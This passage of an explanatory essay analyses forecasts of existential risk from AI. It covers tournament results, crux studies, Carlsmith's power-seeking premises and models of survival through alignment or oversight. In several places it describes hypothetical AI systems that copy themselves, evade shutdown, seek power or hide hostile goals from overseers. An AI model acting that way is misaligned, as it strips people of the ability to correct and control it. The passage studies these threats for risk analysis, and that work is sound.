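The expert figures in the last two rows come from about 30 AI specialists, who thought extinction from AI eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The gap was far wider for 2030, with medians of 0.02% for the AI experts and 0.0001% (one in a million) for the superforecasters. Everyone answered in percentages, a scale that seems to inflate the public's answers about very unlikely events. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

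None of these figures is conditional on anyone building advanced AI. In a follow-up questionnaire, participants estimated the risk assuming that artificial general intelligence has arrived by 2070, which is closer to what the decision rule needs. The term meant AI that can cheaply replace human labor or transforms the world as much. The 78 superforecasters who answered gave a median of 1% for extinction by 2100, up from 0.225% for extinction from AI without the assumption. The AI experts' figure rose from 2% to 6%. The wording may explain part of these increases, because the new question, as Hadshar quotes it, did not name a cause of extinction.

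The earlier illustration assumed a 3% risk if nobody builds AI. On that assumption, building is justified under the superforecasters' 1% estimate even if it makes the surviving world 2% worse. Under the experts' 6% estimate, building is justified only if it makes the surviving world at least 3.2% better.

### Why four months of argument changed so little

The participants who gave high estimates and those who gave low ones ended about as far apart as they started. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no result could embarrass them for decades. In support of this, the people most worried about AI gave unusually high long-range forecasts but not unusual short-range ones. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

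There are also more mundane explanations. Former participants, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and working in teams of a dozen people, mostly under anonymous usernames. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that 59 questions spread the discussion too thin. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes his account at length.

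Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower risks. Among the fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, and among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%. If people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also better at predicting events, these figures are more trustworthy than the headline medians, which are several times higher.

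But the expert figure comes from five people. Superforecasters also scored better because of how well they predicted other superforecasters, who form a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts with each other. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts. More generally, reciprocal scores partly measure how common a person's views are, because people tend to assume that others think as they do, and this hurts the scores of people with rare opinions more.

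### Who the experts were

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Critics conclude that the two groups' forecasts differed mostly because the experts were recruited from a community already worried about AI. The organizers partly agree, and warn in their report that the experts who signed up can't be taken to represent their fields.

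Two comparisons suggest that recruitment isn't the whole explanation. The median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers in general was 5%, compared with 3% among the tournament's AI experts, though the survey's question also covered permanent disempowerment, so one would expect a somewhat higher answer. The experts' median for extinction from nuclear war by 2100 was also higher than the superforecasters', at 0.55% against 0.074%. Effective altruists usually rate nuclear war as a much smaller threat than AI. Toby Ord, a philosopher prominent in the movement, puts the nuclear risk at 0.1% over a century, even though he includes existential catastrophes that fall short of extinction. If the experts had simply shared the movement's opinions, their nuclear figure should have been lower.

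McCluskey objected that the experts weren't qualified enough. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any specialist he met. He recalled that many superforecasters saw the recent progress in AI as another round of hype. Scott Alexander, who writes *Astral Codex Ten*, used this account as a reason not to defer to the results, but still lowered his estimate of the risk of extinction from AI from 33% to 20–25%.

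The forecasts also date from just before the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022. When the institute followed up with a few participants in May 2023, most stood by their numbers. They may have already allowed for such progress or been slow to learn from it.

### What happened to the short-run forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute checked which forecasters had done well. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems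 reached in July 2025.

| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, both groups did worse than someone who answered 50% every time, whose average Brier penalty would have been 0.25. The superforecasters' average penalty is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58.

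The four results in the table favor the experts' view of AI progress by something like 2.5 to 1, which isn't enough to conclude that the experts' 3% for extinction has beaten the superforecasters' 0.38%. That estimate treats the results as a single surprise, because the same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all of them. If they were independent, their four ratios could be multiplied together, and they would favor the experts by about 65 to 1.

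That ratio concerns how fast AI improves, but extinction from advanced AI also depends on what happens once it exists. The follow-up questionnaire roughly separates the two. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before participants assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, and six times afterwards. So most of the gap remains when both groups assume the technology will arrive. McCluskey attributed more of the disagreement to progress, guessing that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century. Those differences can remain even when both groups assume "general intelligence", because people can picture very different machines.

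The superforecasters' error about AI progress might still count against their view of what happens afterwards if both came from the same habit, such as assuming that new technologies disappoint. But that habit helped them on the tournament's climate technology questions. Direct air capture machines removed 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts were also further off on the cost of green hydrogen. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about the first and less accurate about the second.

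The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. That rule would also have been right about extinction in every year that anyone survived to check it, so a good score on questions where little changes is weak evidence of skill at forecasting extinction.

The institute also directly compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is evidence against the idea that accurate forecasters share a view about extinction, whether calm or alarmed. It's a weak test of whether accuracy about AI in particular is related to estimates of long-run risk, because the 38 questions also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

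More of the tournament's questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom the organizers chose as judge, will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

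## Why forecasters disagree and what changes their estimates

After four months of the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed about extinction, and it was unclear what evidence would change either side's mind. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a participant's estimate on the main question. Nearly all the cruxes had to be resolved by 2030, because a question that stays open until 2090 can't help anyone decide whether to build advanced AI.

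### How to measure a crux

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, illustrate the arithmetic with an imaginary forecaster called Alice. She gives a 20% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. She also sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI systems will be able to copy themselves and avoid being shut down, and if that happens she would raise her estimate to 28%. These three numbers determine a fourth, because of the law of total probability:

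risk now = (chance of yes × risk if yes) + (chance of no × risk if no)

For Alice, 20% = (0.35 × 28%) + (0.65 × risk if no), so her estimate of the risk if the answer is no must be 15.7%. Any other figure would contradict the first three numbers, so the researchers asked participants for those three and calculated the last one.

Alice's estimate has a 35% chance of rising by 8 points and a 65% chance of falling by 4.3, and these cancel out on average. This is always true of a consistent forecaster, because if Alice expected the answer to make her more worried on balance, she should be more worried already. The same rule limits how likely someone with a very low estimate can think a large increase is. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of learning something that raises it to 1%.

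The *value of information* is how much a person expects to learn from the answer. If she gives the catastrophe a probability p, her uncertainty about it is

uncertainty = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

This measure of uncertainty is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%. The value of information is Alice's current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty she expects after the answer, which is also how much she expects her logarithmic score to improve. With base-10 logarithms, her uncertainty is 0.2173. It would rise to 0.2575 after a yes, which moves her closer to 50%, and fall to 0.1887 after a no. The weighted average is 0.2128, so she expects to gain 0.0045. That is only about 2% of what she would gain from learning whether the catastrophe will happen, but few of the real cruxes had a higher value.

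A question's *value of discrimination* is how much its answer would narrow the gap between two people's risk estimates. Suppose one person puts the risk at 1% and the other at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only because the first sees a 1% chance of such growth and the second a 44% chance. Learning whether it happened would almost close their 39-point gap. The value is negative for questions whose answers would push people's estimates further apart.

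Two people can learn a lot from the answer to a question without moving closer together on average. If they agree on how likely a yes is, and the same person would be more worried after either answer, the average gap between them in percentage points stays the same, because neither expects their own estimate to move on average. A question can narrow that gap on average only if they disagree about how likely a yes is.

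### Eight weeks of argument

The project had 22 participants. The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasons well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organizers expected them to give more than 10%. Some of the concerned participants were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, where the two had to summarize each other's views. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025.

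The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The most worried skeptic finished at 2% and the least worried member of the other group at 2.4%, so the ranges still didn't overlap. These figures cover extinction and a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. They exclude futures in which billions of people live under AI control. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% and 32%, so the groups disagreed about much more than whether a few people would survive in remote places.

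Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, which had little to do with the skeptics.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement. At the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other group had written about itself. One reader who replied to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics had left out a concerned participant's argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The skeptics had made a similar argument themselves, that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out.

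People rarely convert each other in adversarial collaborations, whatever the subject. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with an intellectual opponent reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave an answer too complicated to classify.

### What would change their minds

Participants and organizers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising ones. They spent about ten minutes on most questions and about an hour on a few. The table shows the median answers to some of these questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the rows may not satisfy the law of total probability exactly.

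| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Skeptics: chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters' median for extinction from AI reaches 5% | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
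| Major powers at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills many people in two separate, escalating events | 5% | 17% | 23.4% | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.10% |
| US economy grows by 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The question in the first row was expected to narrow the gap most. It asked whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do these things outside the laboratory. The two sides disagreed widely about the answer, and the skeptics would raise their estimate tenfold after a yes. Even so, the expected gap between a typical pair of opponents would shrink only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

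The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of the five alignment researchers on a list that included Paul Christiano and Nate Soares halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their own to 6%, and the median skeptic wouldn't change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants are more likely to be treating a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence than to be conforming. If so, the question is a way to ask about evidence that nobody could name in advance.

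An alarming event can be a poor crux if people consider it very unlikely. Skeptics would put the risk at 1.3% if AI killed many people in two escalating events, but they saw only a 1-in-400 chance of that by 2030, so they didn't expect to learn much by waiting for it. The concerned group's answers about these events also show how unstable such conditional estimates are. Their median if the events happened was 37% in a ten-minute version of the question but 17% in the hour-long version. The 17% was lower than their median if the events didn't happen, perhaps because they expected the disasters to provoke a strong response.

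Neither 4% annual growth in the US economy nor a law requiring tests of AI systems before release would have changed the median estimate in either group. So next year's economic data or the next regulation probably won't settle the argument.

These updates affect the decision by different amounts. The comparison here again assumes a 3% risk without AI, and it treats the estimates as the risk if somebody builds it. Both groups saw about a 90% chance of AI that beats humans in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, so assuming its arrival wouldn't change the estimates much. A concerned participant whose estimate falls from 25% to 6% goes from requiring a surviving world 29% better to requiring one 3% better. A skeptic whose estimate rises from 0.1% to 1% would still favor building even if it made the surviving world 2% worse. That rise could reverse the skeptic's decision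 only if the risk without AI were much lower than 3%. At 0.5%, for example, the skeptic would go from accepting a world 0.4% worse to requiring one 0.5% better.

### A disagreement about dates

The groups' estimates were closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, which included extinction, a halving of the population because of misaligned AI, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group's median probability that at least one would happen was 40%, and the skeptics' was 30%. These figures cover the whole set of outcomes, so the skeptics' 30% is not their estimate for extinction alone. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the result doesn't show how much each one narrowed the gap.

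Differences over timing seem to explain much of the disagreement. The concerned group gave a median of 2045 for when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future, while the skeptics gave 2450. If the skeptics are right that most of the danger lies after 2100, a comparison that stops in 2100 counts AI's benefits this century but leaves out most of its risk.

The groups' different dates reflect different ideas about what counts as evidence. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. In the replies to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader pointed out that anyone predicting something unprecedented has to rely on theory. Another answered that long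 arguments about the future are usually wrong even so, and that an argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records. But most of those records come from geopolitical questions that resolved within two years, which weakens the second reader's point.

The study shows that some well-informed people on both sides can spend dozens of hours on each other's arguments, describe them accurately and still disagree by a factor of more than 100. Because the organizers picked the 22 participants for disagreeing, the results can't show how common either view is or how large the gap is among forecasters in general. The median of 11 people is the sixth-highest answer, so one person can move it. Only a few of the highest-ranked cruxes kept their places when the researchers allowed for chance.

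### Do skeptics just not know the arguments?

Severin Field, who wrote *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, thinks unfamiliarity explains some of the skepticism among AI experts. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship that Field attended.

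Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to agree that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. These clusters of opinions don't show that experts divide into two camps, because a smooth range from one view to the other would produce the same correlations. Many respondents also mixed the two views. Overall, 77% said researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have said both.

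Only 21% of respondents knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. This is the claim that intelligent systems will tend to seek things like resources and their own survival because these help with almost any goal. The better respondents knew the term, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those familiar with it, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

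This correlation doesn't tell us who is right. People who know the vocabulary of astrology well are probably also more likely than average to believe in it. Reading the arguments may make people worried but, as with the AI Impacts survey, people who are already worried may also be more likely to read them. A skeptic could even argue that the most concerned respondents are the less informed ones, since they knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

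A better test is to give people the arguments and see whether their opinions change. Field randomly assigned respondents to read either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that didn't mention extinction, and found no significant difference in how their opinions changed. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, so he could easily have missed a modest effect. The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration read far more and talked to people on the concerned side, and their median estimate barely changed. They were mostly superforecasters rather than AI researchers, but their results are evidence against the idea that skeptics would generally agree with the concerned side if they knew its arguments.

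### An audience at Harvard

People who had chosen to attend a talk were easier to persuade. In March 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard event on the book that Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13. Kestin and Soares compared the answers of the 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after the event. Their version of the AI Impacts question assumed that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and it offered seven ranges as answers.

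The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This overstates the shift, because the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9% and 61% of people stayed in the same range. Of the 35 who moved, 29 moved up. If the risk without AI is 3%, as assumed earlier, the change in the mean raises the required improvement in the surviving world from 96% to 125%, a larger increase than the same shift would cause at low risk estimates.

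People who knew the least about the subject moved the most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine moved up and none moved down. Among the ten self-described experts, two moved down and none moved up. Before the event, familiarity was not significantly related to worry. Afterwards, less familiar people were more worried, the opposite of Field's pattern. The direction of the correlation therefore depends on who is asked and what they have just heard.

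The participants were not typical of the public or of AI researchers, whose median on the original question was 5%. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with a title about everyone dying, and half the audience didn't complete both surveys. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. The study had no comparison group that heard a skeptic for an hour, and no later survey to check whether the change lasted. One of the two researchers was also the speaker whose persuasiveness they were measuring. The study is good evidence that an hour of discussion can shift newcomers' estimates, but it isn't evidence about the risk itself, because a good speaker can also persuade people of a false claim.

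### Why strong evidence is hard to produce

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) writes that he sees few people in the AI debate change their minds about anything large unless their friends do. He contrasts this with physicists, who once found it hard to believe that moving clocks run slow, but whom the evidence soon forced to agree. He thinks the arguments on both sides of the AI debate are weak because of the problem itself, not the participants, and he describes three "persuasion paradoxes".

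The most convincing argument for the danger would be a detailed, workable route to extinction, but publishing one would help somebody follow it. Any route that humans can describe in detail also doesn't require superhuman intelligence, so it can't show what a superhuman system would add. And a strong enough argument would lead people to act, which might prevent the catastrophe.

Nielsen says these obstacles exist whether or not the worry is well founded. Skeptics therefore can't dismiss the danger merely because nobody has described a convincing route to catastrophe. But the lack of a description is still slight evidence for their view, because it is certain if no route exists and only likely if one does. Suppose the chance that nobody would have published a convincing route is 80% in a world headed for catastrophe and 100% otherwise. Someone who initially put the probability of catastrophe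 at 20% should then lower it to 16.7%.

Some evidence avoids the first two problems. Evaluators can test whether an AI system copies itself or resists shutdown, and they don't have to publish a way to kill anyone or imagine what a smarter system would do. The third problem is harder to avoid. It may already have affected the 2023 collaboration, where three people lowered their estimates because governments had begun to respond to warnings about AI. A falling estimate can therefore mean that the danger was smaller than people thought, or that they expect the warnings to work. In the second case, governments that did less about the danger because the estimate had fallen would remove the reason it fell.

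## Building an estimate from steps and pooling many estimates

Someone can give a single number for the risk without explaining it. One way to show the reasoning is to split a catastrophe into steps that all have to happen, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. For example, if there is a 50% chance that a company builds a dangerous system, and a 20% chance that such a system escapes once built, the chance of both is 10%.

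### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy, and that make plans and understand what they would gain from having power over people. He estimates the probability of a catastrophe in which these systems permanently disempower nearly all humans by 2070, which need not involve killing anyone.

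The table shows his probability for each premise, given the ones above it, and the running product. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to superforecasters. Carlsmith published their May 2023 medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
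| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
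| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

One commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% estimate means being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen, which seemed far too confident. The steps show where that confidence comes from. About 48 of the 95 percentage points come from futures in which nobody can affordably build such systems by 2070, or nobody has a strong reason to. Another 31 come from futures in which safe systems aren't much harder to build than dangerous ones. Only the remaining 15 or so depend mainly on dangerous systems doing limited harm or on people stopping them in time.

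The 48 points don't help someone deciding whether to build the systems. If the first two premises are true, Carlsmith's other four numbers give a risk of 9.9%. If the risk without advanced AI is 3%, as in earlier sections, and we treat permanent disempowerment as equally bad as extinction, the surviving world with AI has to be 7.6% better than the one without it for building to be worthwhile. With the 5.1% total, it would have to be 2.3% better.

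In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in a note that gives no new probabilities for the premises. Greater confidence that people will build the systems can't explain the whole change, because even certainty about the first two premises brings the product only to 9.9%. He must have changed his mind about at least one later premise or counted routes to disaster that the premises leave out. Small changes throughout would be enough, since raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15% of its value doubles the product.

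Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives a 42% probability that the first three premises are all true, twice Carlsmith's figure. For the last three premises, the product is 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They disagree most about whether a trillion-dollar failure would grow into a permanent loss of human power.

The forecasters also gave a lower probability than Carlsmith that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe (40%, compared with his 95%). Carlsmith sees this as largely an ethical question, so he has less reason to defer to them on it. But substituting his figure for theirs raises the product of their estimates only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

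The superforecasters' median estimate for the whole argument was 1%, about five times the product of their median estimates for the individual steps. They may still have been consistent, because the median of several people's products can differ from the product of their medians. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two steps. The first gives 10% and 90%, the second gives 90% and 10%, and the third gives 10% and 10%. The median for each step is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%. But the three people's own totals are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%.

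Carlsmith became somewhat less confident after seeing the superforecasters' lower estimates, though the reviewers' written arguments hadn't moved him much. He reasoned that higher estimates would have made him more confident in his view, so lower ones had to make him at least a little less confident.

### Four ways to survive

Carlsmith lists what has to go wrong. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, list what could save humanity instead. They describe four protections:

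- **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard, so AI never becomes extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues define destruction broadly to include extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. They consider a period of a few thousand years, far longer than Carlsmith's.

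If each of the four protections has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, the chance of destruction is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The table adds three more of their examples. Its last column shows the risk if extremely powerful AI exists, calculated by multiplying only the chances that alignment and oversight fail.

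| Technical plateau fails | Cultural plateau fails | Alignment fails | Oversight fails | Destruction | Destruction if extremely powerful AI exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 25% |
| 90% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 21.6% | 30% |
| 95% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 47.9% | 72% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 65.6% | 81% |

The decision rule should use the figures in the last column. In the 50% case, the surviving world with AI has to be 29% better to justify a 25% risk, but only 3.5% better to justify a 6.25% risk. The 6.25% figure is particularly misleading for someone deciding whether to support a ban, because it already counts a possible ban as one of the protections. She could conclude that the risk is too low to justify a ban partly because she expects one. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, when choosing a safety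 strategy, the probability of doom under that strategy may be more relevant than the overall probability.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Someone who sees an 80% chance that one of the plateaus saves us must still accept a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk below 5%, they must then give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance of working. Cappelen and colleagues call this quite a strong attitude. But two protections that each have a 50% chance of working already reach 75% together, so an optimist only needs to give each slightly more than a 50% chance.

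Their case against optimism is stronger if oversight has to last thousands of years, because small risks accumulate. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, it would have a 95% chance of failing at some point in 3,000 years. They also expect periods when new AI abilities get ahead of the methods for controlling them, even if those methods are usually ahead. These arguments matter less for a decision that looks only a century ahead, since the same annual risk gives a 9.5% chance of failure over 100 years.

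### What multiplication can get wrong

Both methods multiply the chances of things going wrong, so each extra step lowers the estimate unless that step is certain to go wrong. Cappelen and colleagues accidentally illustrate this. They give a range of roughly 24% to 81% for someone who thinks each of four protections has a 5–25% chance of working, but the lower figure should be 32% (0.75⁴). A fifth protection would lower it to 24%.

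Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the resulting error the "multiple-stage fallacy". Many people hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, even when the earlier steps make it almost inevitable. Someone who never goes above 90% can't give a six-step catastrophe a probability above 53%, or a twelve-step one a probability above 28%. The number of steps depends partly on presentation, because the same scenario can often be described in three steps or twelve.

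Nate Soares makes a related objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He agrees that the risk is at least 5% but thinks that number is much too low. His own estimate has three steps, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. He thinks many things must go right for humanity to survive. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* also objects that Carlsmith asks how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, when the goal should be to reach a state where one is extremely unlikely.

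Turning the argument around this way introduces the opposite bias. Suppose someone lists six independent ways for AI to destroy humanity and gives each a 10% chance, because lower numbers feel overconfident. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. With twelve ways, it rises to 72%. People can therefore move the total toward what they already believe, either lowering it by dividing one disaster into more steps or raising it by thinking of more disasters.

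Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He replies that people who estimate the conclusion directly, or from very few premises, may overlook how many things must happen for it to be true, and that some events do require many. To check his answer, he restated the argument with fewer premises in an appendix and wrote another version in terms of things going well. He also accepts that his total is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070, because disaster could happen even if a premise is false. For example, scientists might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. In the discussion of the draft, he guessed that such cases would add a percentage point or two.

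People can also wrongly treat linked steps as independent. Suppose alignment and oversight each have a 50% chance of failing when considered separately. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 25%. But a system with hostile goals may hide them from its overseers, as Cappelen and colleagues recognize. If oversight fails 90% of the time when alignment has failed, the chance of both is 45%. Multiplication still gives the right answer if the 50% for alignment is multiplied by this 90%. Carlsmith worries that people struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true, and so give answers closer to 50%.

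Links between steps can also lower the total. If an AI system caused a trillion dollars of damage, governments might take the problem of controlling AI far more seriously than they do now. Someone who ignored this response would overestimate the chance of permanent disempowerment.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A careful chain of steps can produce a very low risk estimate and still contain an unnoticed error. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg drew attention to this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), partly in response to fears that a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth. An estimate should include the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. The calculation is the same weighted average as for a crux, where the open question is whether the argument is sound.

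Suppose an argument gives an extinction risk of one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is 1%. The total risk is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in 10,000. That is 100 times the argument's estimate, and about 99% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. An argument that gave a risk of one in a billion would leave the total almost unchanged, unless it was also less likely to be flawed.

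The correction matters most for tiny estimates. Suppose any argument about AI has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 5% if the argument is flawed. The product of the superforecasters' medians then rises from 0.2% to 0.7%, while Carlsmith's 5.1% hardly changes. An argument that puts the risk at 90% falls to 81.5%.

A skeptic can dispute how high the risk would be if the argument were flawed, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. If that risk is one in 10,000 instead of 1%, the total in the first example is about one in 500,000. The correction therefore depends on another estimate of the same danger, made without relying on the argument. It still means that anyone who claims a risk like one in 15 million has to be almost certain of their reasoning, or have a separate reason to think the risk is tiny even if the reasoning fails.

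### Combining several people's estimates

A government that consults many people needs to combine their estimates into one number, and the surveys described earlier report both medians and means. Suppose five people put the risk from building advanced AI at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The table shows three ways of combining their answers, again assuming a 3% risk without AI.

| Method | Combined risk | How much better the surviving world with AI has to be |
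|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.1% | 3% |
| Mean | 23.2% | 26% |

To calculate the geometric mean of odds, we turn each probability into odds by dividing it by the probability that the event doesn't happen. So 20% becomes 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25, and 90% becomes 9. We then multiply the five odds and take the fifth root, which gives 0.065. Finally, we turn that back into a probability, which is 6.1%.

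As the survey results showed, the median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest answers are. This is useful if extreme answers are often careless mistakes, and harmful if the people who give them know something the others don't. If the five agree about everything except the risk from building, the median also predicts how they would vote, because a majority will choose whatever the person who answered 5% would choose.

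The geometric mean of odds treats a change from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 as about as important as a change from 50% to 9%, because both divide the odds by about ten. If new evidence doubles everyone's odds, the combined odds also double, which is an attractive property. But the method is very sensitive to small answers. If the least worried person answered one in 15 million instead of 0.1%, the combined risk would fall from 6.1% to 0.9%, while the mean would fall by only 0.02 percentage points. As the experiment with "1 in X" answers suggested, an answer that small may depend heavily on how the question was asked.

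For someone who has to decide now and thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct choice. The decision rule multiplies the value of each outcome by the chance of reaching it. A one-in-five chance that the risk is 90% therefore adds 18 percentage points, even if the other four people think it is small. (This assumes that the value of a surviving world doesn't depend on who is right.)

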